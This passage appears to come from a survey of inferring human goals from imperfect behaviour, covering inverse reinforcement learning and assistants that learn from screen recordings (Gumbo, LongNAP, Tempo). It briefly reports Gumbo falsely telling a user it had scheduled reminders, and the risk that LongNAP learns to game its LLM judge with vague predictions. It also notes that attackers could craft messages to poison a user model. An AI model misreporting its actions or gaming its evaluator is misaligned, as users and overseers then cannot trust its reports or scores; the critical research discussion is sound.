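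The formula also shows that a good fit is no evidence for the model, because the model can reproduce any such policy exactly with some reward function, whatever biases produced the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the related point that a wrong decision model still leads to a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the person's own. Adding a second environment can expose a wrong model, because one reward function must then explain both sets of choices.

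Economists have worked on the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects the two fields, reports a result from van der Laan and colleagues that the rewards can be determined exactly if the observer knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For instance, the observer might assume that staying put always gives the student zero reward. That zero comes from the observer's assumption, not from the student's behaviour.

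*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) aims only to find the set of actions an agent might take when conditions change, treating the agent's whole model of the world, including its rewards, as uncertain. In the bridge example, this would mean listing what the courier might do when the bridge reopens, without deciding which explanation is true. An assistant could then act when every remaining explanation supports the same action, and ask when they differ.

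### What people say, see and think

Asking people what they want helps an observer separate their goals from their errors only if the observer assumes that people usually know what they want and say so. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, speaking is another action, so a planner that ignores rewards can produce a smoker's statement that they want to stop, just as it can produce the smoking. Assuming that people usually know and report their goals is much weaker than assuming a full model of their planning, but people have blind spots about their own biases, and their answers can depend on how someone asks.

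An apparent mistake may also come from a gap in the record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers settings such as healthcare, where a doctor may react to something missing from the patient's file. Its method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation, though this doesn't prove that the doctor saw anything that wasn't recorded.

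Changes in behaviour over time may also help separate goals from errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people assume a fixed policy, and instead infers the preferences of someone who is still learning. Suppose the smoker gives in on 90 of the first 100 evenings, 60 of the next 100 and 20 of the last 100. The person smoked on 170 of the 300 evenings, but the decline suggests that they want to stop. This inference assumes that people get better at achieving what they want.

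Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the decision process. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. She calls in both cases, although her goals are opposite. Looking inside a program that plays for Alice would show which explanation is right, because the program would estimate her chances from either the cards or Bob's behaviour.

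That works only if we know what the program's variables stand for. If Alice were human, we would have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain. We could also wait for a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but to interpret her choice we would still have to assume that she tries to get what she wants.

### The cost of a slightly wrong model

Any practical assistant's model of human error will be roughly right at best. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much this distorts the inferred reward. They measure the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true policy and the assumed one.

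In the worst case, having a nearly correct model of a person puts no useful limit on the error in the inferred reward. For any recording with continuous actions, Hong and colleagues can construct a hypothetical person who is as close to the assumed model as we like, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They change the person's probabilities only at the recorded actions. Suppose a driver turned the wheel by exactly 3.217 degrees. The true policy could have a tall, extremely narrow peak at that angle under a very different reward. The peak covers so few angles that the two policies are almost the same, but it makes the recorded action far more probable under the different reward. Real people are unlikely to have biases at precisely the angles in the data.

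The favourable case requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least some amount c. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has already made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more rewarding still can't reverse this. Then:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. Improving the human model enough to cut the divergence to a quarter halves this limit to 0.1. When c is small, meaning that behaviour barely responds to the reward, the bound is too loose to help. With a c of 0.01, a divergence of 0.01 would allow an expected squared error of 2.

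Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward in grid worlds and Lunar Lander, with simulated biases and with data from people. However, they describe a simple navigation problem that violates their condition. They also assume that only one reward fits the data under the true human model, which sets aside the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Even a small reward error can have large effects in a new environment.

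Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the exact conditions under which a mismatch does no harm. Getting β wrong is often harmless, because the program can compensate by rescaling every reward, which leaves rankings unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the mismatch in this way and bounds the resulting loss in the person's performance by a term that grows with the square of the mismatch, so the bound is four times as large for a 20% mismatch as for a 10% one.

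This is compatible with the earlier finding that overestimating β is particularly harmful, because that finding applies when the program can't rescale the rewards. In the folder example, every click has a fixed penalty of 1, so an assistant that assumes too high a β can't compensate by shrinking the rewards and becomes overconfident about the goal. A single rescaling also can't correct a β that changes from one situation to another.

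Other small mismatches can cause large errors, as Skalse and Abate show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). The discount factor is a simple example. If a person with a discount factor of 0.98 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger one 100 steps later, the later reward must be worth 1/0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 7.5. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would infer a value of about 2.7, less than half the true one.

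### When mistakes reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that mistakes can also make inference easier. Suppose two people both prefer option A to option B, one by a little and the other by a lot. If they are perfectly rational, both always choose A, so an observer can't tell whose preference is stronger. If β is 1, someone who values A by 1 more than B chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who values it by 2 more chooses it 88% of the time. An observer who knows β can therefore infer the strength of a preference from enough choices.

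Short-sightedness can have the same effect. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave a driver one of four reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into a gap between two cars under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. When the driver planned three steps ahead, an observer with a correct model of the driver gained about one bit of information, equivalent to halving the number of possible rewards.

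They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in random problems with 64 possible reward functions. For seven of them, some degree of irrationality made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was based on prospect theory, which describes how people perceive gains and losses.

These gains disappeared when the observer used the wrong model. Assuming Boltzmann behaviour could mislead the observer so badly that it would have done better to ignore the person's actions. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. A Boltzmann observer infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

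An approximate model of the person's bias often avoided the worst of this. An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann behaviour. The observer also did better if it modelled a person who looks only a few steps ahead as one who discounts the future heavily, or the reverse. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But the observer learns more from a biased person than from a rational one only if it models the bias precisely, and all the demonstrators in the study were simulated.

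## Assistants that learn from recorded computer use, 2024–2026

Most of the methods described so far require a designer to list the situations an assistant may meet, and usually the possible goals or the features of the reward as well. A designer can do this for a kitchen game with eight dishes, but not for a working day in which a person answers email, compares flats in two cities and repairs a spreadsheet. Language and vision models make most of this listing unnecessary. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can turn a screenshot into a description such as "comparing rents in Leeds". A language model can then propose a goal that no designer listed, such as moving before the school year starts.

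But the assistant loses exact probabilities. In Fern and colleagues' model, the goals are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to one, and evidence for one goal is evidence against the others. Several descriptions in ordinary language can be true at once, since a person can be planning a move, worrying about money and putting off a report. The assistant also has no table of π(a|s,g) from which to calculate how strongly a click supports a goal. It relies on the language model to weigh the evidence, which some models did badly when researchers tested them as sources of probabilities over goals.

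### Learning from edits

CAP learned from the values its secretary typed over its suggestions. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to writing assistants. People often correct a draft before they use it, so collecting the corrections requires no extra work from them. Gao and colleagues assume that the edits come from a hidden preference, which can be described in words ("bullet points, brief") and may depend on the kind of document. This description takes the place of the goal g.

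Their algorithm, CIPHER, repeats four steps:

1. Find the earlier documents most similar to the new one, and retrieve the preference stored with each.
2. Have the language model merge these preferences into one description, and use it in the prompt for the new draft.
3. Measure the person's edits as the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that one would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the draft to the final text.
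4. If this number exceeds a set tolerance, have the language model describe a preference that would explain the edits, and store the answer. Otherwise, store the description used for the draft.

The exception in the last step is needed because a language model prompted to explain why a person made no edits would infer that the person has no preferences, even though the draft may already have satisfied them.

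CIPHER never retrains the language model, which would be expensive to do for every user and could undo behaviour that the model's developers had tested for safety. Users can also read and correct the stored descriptions. But CIPHER stores only one explanation of each edit, whichever the language model gives. If someone turns a long paragraph into three short bullet points, they may want bullet points, brevity or both. A Bayesian assistant would keep all three possibilities until a later edit distinguished them. Retrieving several similar documents gives CIPHER some protection against a wrong explanation.

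Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and writing emails, with 200 documents for each task. GPT-4 simulated the person, with a different hidden preference for each type of document. For example, news articles had to be retold as playful stories for young children, and Wikipedia pages had to be summarised as bullet points. CIPHER, which was not given the document types, produced text that needed less editing than the output of the methods they compared it with, and its descriptions of the preferences resembled the hidden ones.

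GPT-4 also wrote the drafts and inferred the preferences, so the experiment shows that one copy of a model can recover instructions that another copy is following. The simulated person also edited every draft that it judged to miss the preference. A real person may send a mediocre email rather than fix it, and CIPHER would count that as approval.

### Sentences with confidence scores

An assistant can also learn from work it took no part in. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that watches the screen and collects sentences about the person, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the program might give "the user is invited to a friend's wedding" a score of 1.0 and "the user needs to buy or rent a suit" a score of 0.4.

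The program takes a screenshot when the person types or clicks, and a vision-language model describes what is on it and what the person did. An audit step then tries to block anything the person would not expect the program to keep. A language model explains what the person seems to be doing, writes sentences based on that explanation and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. Shaikh and colleagues use this rating because the probabilities a language model assigns to its own words are often too high. The program then searches for related older sentences and has the language model revise them in light of the new ones.

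The revision step takes the place of Bayes' rule. In one example, the program has given a score of 6 to the sentence that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing. It then gives a 6 to a new sentence, that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised sentence, that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, gets a 10. If each observation alone would raise an even chance to 60%, and the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives 69% for both together, well short of certainty. The comparison is loose because the revised sentence makes a slightly different claim, but nothing in the method requires the score to follow from the evidence.

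Shaikh and colleagues tested the scores on the latest 200 emails from each of 18 people. Participants judged 76% of the sentences correct, including all of those with the highest score. In a second study, five people let the program watch their screens for five days and judged 79% of its sentences correct.

To check whether the confidence scores matched the results, the researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each sentence's confidence and its outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). A lower Brier score is better. For instance, a true sentence with a confidence of 0.4 adds (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36, to the sum. The last column of the table gives, for comparison, the Brier score of a program that assigned every sentence the same confidence, equal to the overall share of true sentences.

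| Study | Sentences judged correct | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, 18 people | 76% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Screen, 5 people | 79% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

By this comparison, the scores were barely better than a constant in the email study and clearly worse in the screen study, though Shaikh and colleagues describe them as well calibrated in both. Most of the error came from true sentences with low scores. This is safer than giving false sentences high scores, because an assistant that underrates its knowledge will stay silent too often instead of acting on a false belief. The scores can also help an assistant choose when to speak, as CAP's track records did, since the sentences with the top score in the email study were all correct.

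The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because it is easy to write true sentences about someone. A version of the program that could not search for older sentences and one that could neither search nor revise were right 73% to 74% of the time, about as often as the full program. But when participants compared the versions' output directly, they preferred the full program's sentences in 62% of comparisons, against 46% and 42% for the reduced versions.

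Some of the errors came from treating everything on the screen as evidence about the person. One participant had received a phishing email, and the program concluded with fairly high confidence that the participant was interested in the email's topic. Like the rope in Charniak and Goldman's closet, the email was present but wasn't part of any plan of the participant's.

### Deciding when to interrupt

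Shaikh and colleagues used these sentences to run an assistant called Gumbo, which proposes ways to help and tries to carry them out. Let p be the probability that the person would find a suggestion useful and B the benefit if they do. C₁ is the cost of an unwanted suggestion and C₂ the cost of withholding a useful one. Gumbo makes the suggestion if:

p · B − (1 − p) · C₁ > −p · C₂

With a benefit of 6 for a wanted suggestion, a penalty of 4 for an unwanted one and a penalty of 2 for a missed one, Gumbo should make a suggestion if the probability that the person wants it is above one third. Eric Horvitz, a co-author, had used this kind of reasoning in Lumière, where experts supplied the probabilities. In Gumbo, a language model estimates all four numbers after reading the sentences about the person.

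The formula still let too many suggestions through. It considers each one separately, although a tenth interruption in a minute is more annoying than the first. Shaikh and colleagues therefore limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute.

The five participants used Gumbo for four days after it had silently observed them for a day. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant received a plan for a cross-country move that accounted for the budget, the moving date and a roommate, although half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English. Participants judged another 21% of suggestions to be on the right track but said they failed in execution. For example, Gumbo told one participant that it had scheduled reminders when it had no access to the reminder system. Two participants wanted to keep using it. All five were acquaintances of the researchers or friends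 of acquaintances, so they may have been more patient than strangers.

### LongNAP and the next two minutes

A prediction of what someone will do next is easier to check than a statement about their interests, because anyone can wait and see what the person does. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) train a model, LongNAP, by comparing its predictions with what the person did. LongNAP takes descriptions of a person's last 16 actions, with screenshots, and predicts the next eight. An action covers about 15 seconds on average, so LongNAP uses about four minutes of activity to predict the next two minutes.

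Shaikh and colleagues used phone screenshots that an earlier Stanford project had collected from 257 adults. They selected 20 people who used their phones for at least an hour every day between 16 March and 12 April 2021. The 1.9 million screenshots from those four weeks cover about 1,800 hours of screen time. A vision-language model grouped the screenshots and wrote about 360,000 descriptions of actions, with no labelling by hand.

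LongNAP makes a prediction in two stages. Suppose a researcher has just read some critical reviews of a paper. LongNAP first writes a short note about what may be happening, and uses the words in the note to search its memory of earlier observations and notes. The search might find that the researcher puts off writing, delegates work to co-authors and contacts them on Slack. LongNAP then writes a longer note that takes these habits into account, and uses it to predict that the researcher will check their experimental results, open Slack and message the co-authors.

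During training, LongNAP produces four such predictions for each moment. A separate language model, the judge, compares each one with what the person did and scores the match from 0 to 1. Training makes predictions that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. With scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.35, so only the last prediction becomes more likely. LongNAP stores the note behind the best prediction in its memory. It goes through the recordings in chronological order, so it cannot look up events that have not happened yet.

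This lets LongNAP learn in two ways. Training slowly changes how it predicts in general, while the memory makes a single event, such as a new appointment, available immediately. In tests with five people, removing the notes lowered the average score from 0.38 to 0.30, and removing the search lowered it to 0.32. For two of the five, removing the search made almost no difference.

### How well it predicts

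LongNAP is built on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks of data, tuned it on the third and tested it on the fourth. They compared it with Qwen after ordinary fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning, and with prompted versions of Qwen and of Google's larger Gemini 3.0 Flash. The last column shows the results when two of the researchers compared predictions by eye.

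| Method | Average score from the judge | Comparisons won, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| LongNAP | 0.38 | 79.0% |
| Gemini, prompted with similar past actions | 0.27 | 58.5% |
| Gemini, prompted with recent actions only | 0.26 | 55.0% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 0.21 | 29.5% |
| Qwen, prompted with similar past actions | 0.20 | 45.0% |
| Qwen, prompted with recent actions only | 0.18 | 33.0% |

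LongNAP scored 79% higher than fine-tuning and 39% higher than the best prompting method. The absolute gains were 0.17 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Individual results also varied widely around the average. One participant used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. LongNAP scored 0.46 for this person, compared with 0.42 from prompting Gemini. Another looked at houses by day and switched between social media apps at night, and LongNAP raised this person's score from 0.24 to 0.39.

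Learning about the individual seems essential. When Shaikh and colleagues trained one LongNAP on ten people and tested it on five others, it beat the best prompting method by only 13%, and for two of the five it did no better. Individual models for the same five people scored between 0.34 and 0.41.

Shaikh and colleagues count a prediction as well aligned if the judge gives it at least 0.5, which LongNAP's predictions achieved 17.1% of the time. They measured its confidence by drawing 20 predictions for each moment and checking how similar they were. In the 10% of cases where the predictions agreed most, 25.9% were well aligned, so an assistant that acted only in those cases would still be wrong about three times in four. At least one of the 20 predictions was well aligned 36.3% of the time, but an assistant would not know which one to choose.

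### What the judge leaves uncertain

Gemini 3.0 Flash was the judge in both training and the final test, so LongNAP, unlike the other methods, had many chances to learn which predictions this judge scores highly. If the judge scores vague predictions too highly, for example, LongNAP could improve its score by making them. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge this risk for longer training runs.

The main safeguard against this is the researchers' own comparisons. Across 300 judgements, they also put LongNAP first by a wide margin, so pleasing the judge is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But they ranked fine-tuning last, while the judge placed it just above the prompted versions of Qwen. LongNAP's lead over fine-tuning is therefore probably real, but its size depends on who is judging.

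Comparisons of this kind rank predictions but don't show whether any of them is good, so the 17.1% depends on the judge alone. In one of the paper's examples, a person opens a page of experiment results, clicks on a chart and then switches to another program. A prediction that they will open the page, move a slider on a chart and keep studying the results scores 0.6. That prediction is accurate enough to help an assistant fetch a relevant document, but not to let it click on the person's behalf.

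The descriptions of what people did are uncertain too. To check them, the researchers recorded three ten-minute sessions on a computer and described the actions by hand. The automatic descriptions scored 0.70 against these when the model had keystrokes and clicks, and 0.60 when it had only images, which are all the phone recordings contain. Some of LongNAP's apparent mistakes may therefore be correct predictions of actions that were described wrongly, and some of its apparent successes may match descriptions that are wrong.

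Even a perfect LongNAP would only copy the person. Its notes may mention habits and aims, but training rewards them only for leading to accurate predictions, and the researchers leave open whether the notes describe the person's real reasons. They also released SleepWalk, a simple assistant that carries out the predicted actions, but point out that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a program that helps them do it.

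### From actions to motives

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer why people do what they do. Their method first collects plain observations, such as which documents a person opened. A language model then looks for groups of observations from the same day that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive for each group. It repeats the process on each day's proposed motives to find motives that recur across days.

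An observation can belong to several groups. For example, if a student spends the morning on administrative tasks, she may be taking on too much, given that she has volunteered for more duties, or she may be procrastinating, given her list of urgent unfinished work. The method can keep both conclusions, but it doesn't calculate how probable each one is.

Nine people rated sentences from Zhao and colleagues' method and from a general user model on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the method's sentences much higher for revealing who they were (an average of 1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), although the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

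In a second study, 12 people compared actions proposed by two assistants, one using the inferred motives and the other using facts about the task. For someone writing a report who switched between websites when the work felt uncertain, the first assistant proposed dividing the work into small steps with planned breaks, and the second proposed an outline. Participants rated the first assistant's proposals higher for meeting their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7), but rated both assistants' proposals equally useful in the moment. Because the second assistant had no information about the person beyond the task, the study shows that personal information helps, but doesn't show whether this way of inferring motives is better than another.

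The method can also infer too much from behaviour. Its output for one participant described cooking with friends as in conflict with his research and implied that this was a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but didn't think anything was wrong. For another participant, the program drew conclusions about her character from observing her during the week of her spring holiday. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates or allowing the model to give no interpretation.

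### Goals that observation leaves open

Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* that more data or better models cannot always settle such questions. Someone might compare the cost of living in another city and look up its schools because they want a stable home for a growing family, or because they want to leave a place where they no longer feel they belong. This is an instance of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved in general, and ordinary assistants will encounter it.

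Sapkota and colleagues therefore have the person and the program work out the goals together. Their system, Tempo, starts with 12 questions about the person's roles, routines and priorities, but does not ask for their goals. It then groups what appears on the screen into actions, actions into recurring activities, and activities into long-term goals. The person can rewrite a goal, remove it, merge it with another, or move an activity to the goal it serves. Tempo keeps these edits fixed when it revises the rest.

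Fourteen people used Tempo for a week. They rated 80% of its goals positively for accuracy, but two reduced versions did about as well, at 79%. The answers to the 12 questions raised the share of goals rated positively for reflecting people's priorities from 73% to 87%. Grouping actions into activities made the whole set of goals more representative of what people were working towards.

Part of the benefit of the questions may come from repeating people's answers back to them. One participant complained that Tempo had interpreted ordinary actions through what they had written, and another objected that they were not changing careers to become a software engineer. A more general weakness of asking people to rate descriptions of themselves is that they tend to accept vague ones as true of them in particular, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Sapkota and colleagues mention this risk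 and report that several participants accepted flattering goals without looking at the evidence.

People also can't always supply the right answer. One participant could see that a goal was wrong but didn't know the real one, and wanted Tempo to offer alternatives. Tempo's choice of alternatives would then influence the answer, as the wording of a question does.

Some participants changed their behavior because they were being watched. One worked harder than usual, one avoided distractions, and one blocked WhatsApp for the week. Keyhole recognition assumes that observation doesn't change what people do, so this breaks its assumption, and Tempo would have learned the goals these participants wanted to show. The effect seemed to fade for some of the others as they got used to the program.

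### Improving a task with a known goal

When a person's goal is already clear, an assistant can focus on how well they are pursuing it. *The Invisible Mentor* (Yan, Head and colleagues, 2025) presents InvisibleMentor, an assistant that watches people work in Excel and suggests faster methods once they have finished. In one example, someone standardises a column by replacing "W" with "Woman". The replacement apparently garbles longer entries that begin with the same letter, and the person repairs them with more replacements. InvisibleMentor describes these steps, explains why they are error-prone and offers a formula that standardises the column in one step.

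InvisibleMentor learns a person's habits without copying them, like the secretary in Fern and colleagues' comparison. It samples one image every five seconds. GPT-4.1, a model that reads both images and text, reconstructs the person's actions from these images, then looks for inefficient sequences and returns up to three suggestions. Because it examines the whole session, it can find repetition that isn't visible in any single step.

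On 25 recordings of short tasks, the reconstruction scored about 90% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and invented actions. It found insertions and deletions reliably but missed small visual changes. For instance, it overlooked bolding in 58% of the sessions where someone had bolded text.

Twenty people then worked on realistic spreadsheet problems and compared InvisibleMentor's suggestions with those of Excel Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, which they had to prompt. They found InvisibleMentor's suggestions more relevant and easier to follow, and getting them took less effort, though some said Excel Copilot was better for a quick fix. The researchers had chosen the problems, so InvisibleMentor did not have to infer anyone's goals. In ordinary work, a slow method may have a purpose that the recording doesn't show, such as checking each entry by eye.

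### Consent and privacy

A recording of someone's screen can contain passwords, medical letters and messages from other people. The research groups protected this data partly by controlling where it went. Shaikh and colleagues ran the general user models using open models on servers that only the research team could use, and recommended that people host such programs themselves. For LongNAP, Shaikh and colleagues sent screenshots to Gemini through a Google Cloud service that Stanford had approved for health data, and trained the predictor on machines they managed.

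Tempo's participants agreed to let Gemini process their screenshots under a contract that prohibited Google from training on them. They could pause the recording, exclude applications and websites, and delete individual images. A program on each participant's computer deleted images containing details such as card numbers before anything else could process them. At the end of the study, Sapkota and colleagues deleted the data from participants' computers.

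Automatic filters did not catch everything. In the email study, participants flagged 7 of 180 sentences as privacy violations. One participant was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. The program had used the friends' messages too, although only the participant had agreed to the study. In the screen study, another participant objected that the program had stored conclusions about sensitive topics. The audit step had treated the participant's conversations with others about these topics as evidence that the participant would not mind the program recording them. But people can tell a friend something without consenting to a permanent record of it, and this participant wanted a stricter standard than their behaviour implied.

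Controls such as a pause button also depend on people remembering that the recording is on, and some participants in both the Gumbo and Tempo studies forgot. The participants were volunteers, and one said they would never have installed Gumbo without knowing and trusting the researcher. An employer that recorded its staff to train an agent would collect the same kind of material from people who might not feel free to refuse. Shaikh and colleagues warn of surveillance and say that companies might build user models from activity in their own applications without consent.

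The inferences need protection as well as the images. Sapkota and colleagues point out that a screenshot shows one moment, while Tempo's list of goals draws on a week or more of activity to describe what someone is trying to achieve and why. They recommend guarding the list as carefully as a password. An attacker might also want to change what a program infers. The phishing email altered a participant's user model by accident, but someone could write messages to do so on purpose and mislead every application that consults the model. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that the program could ask the person to confirm anything that seems out of character.
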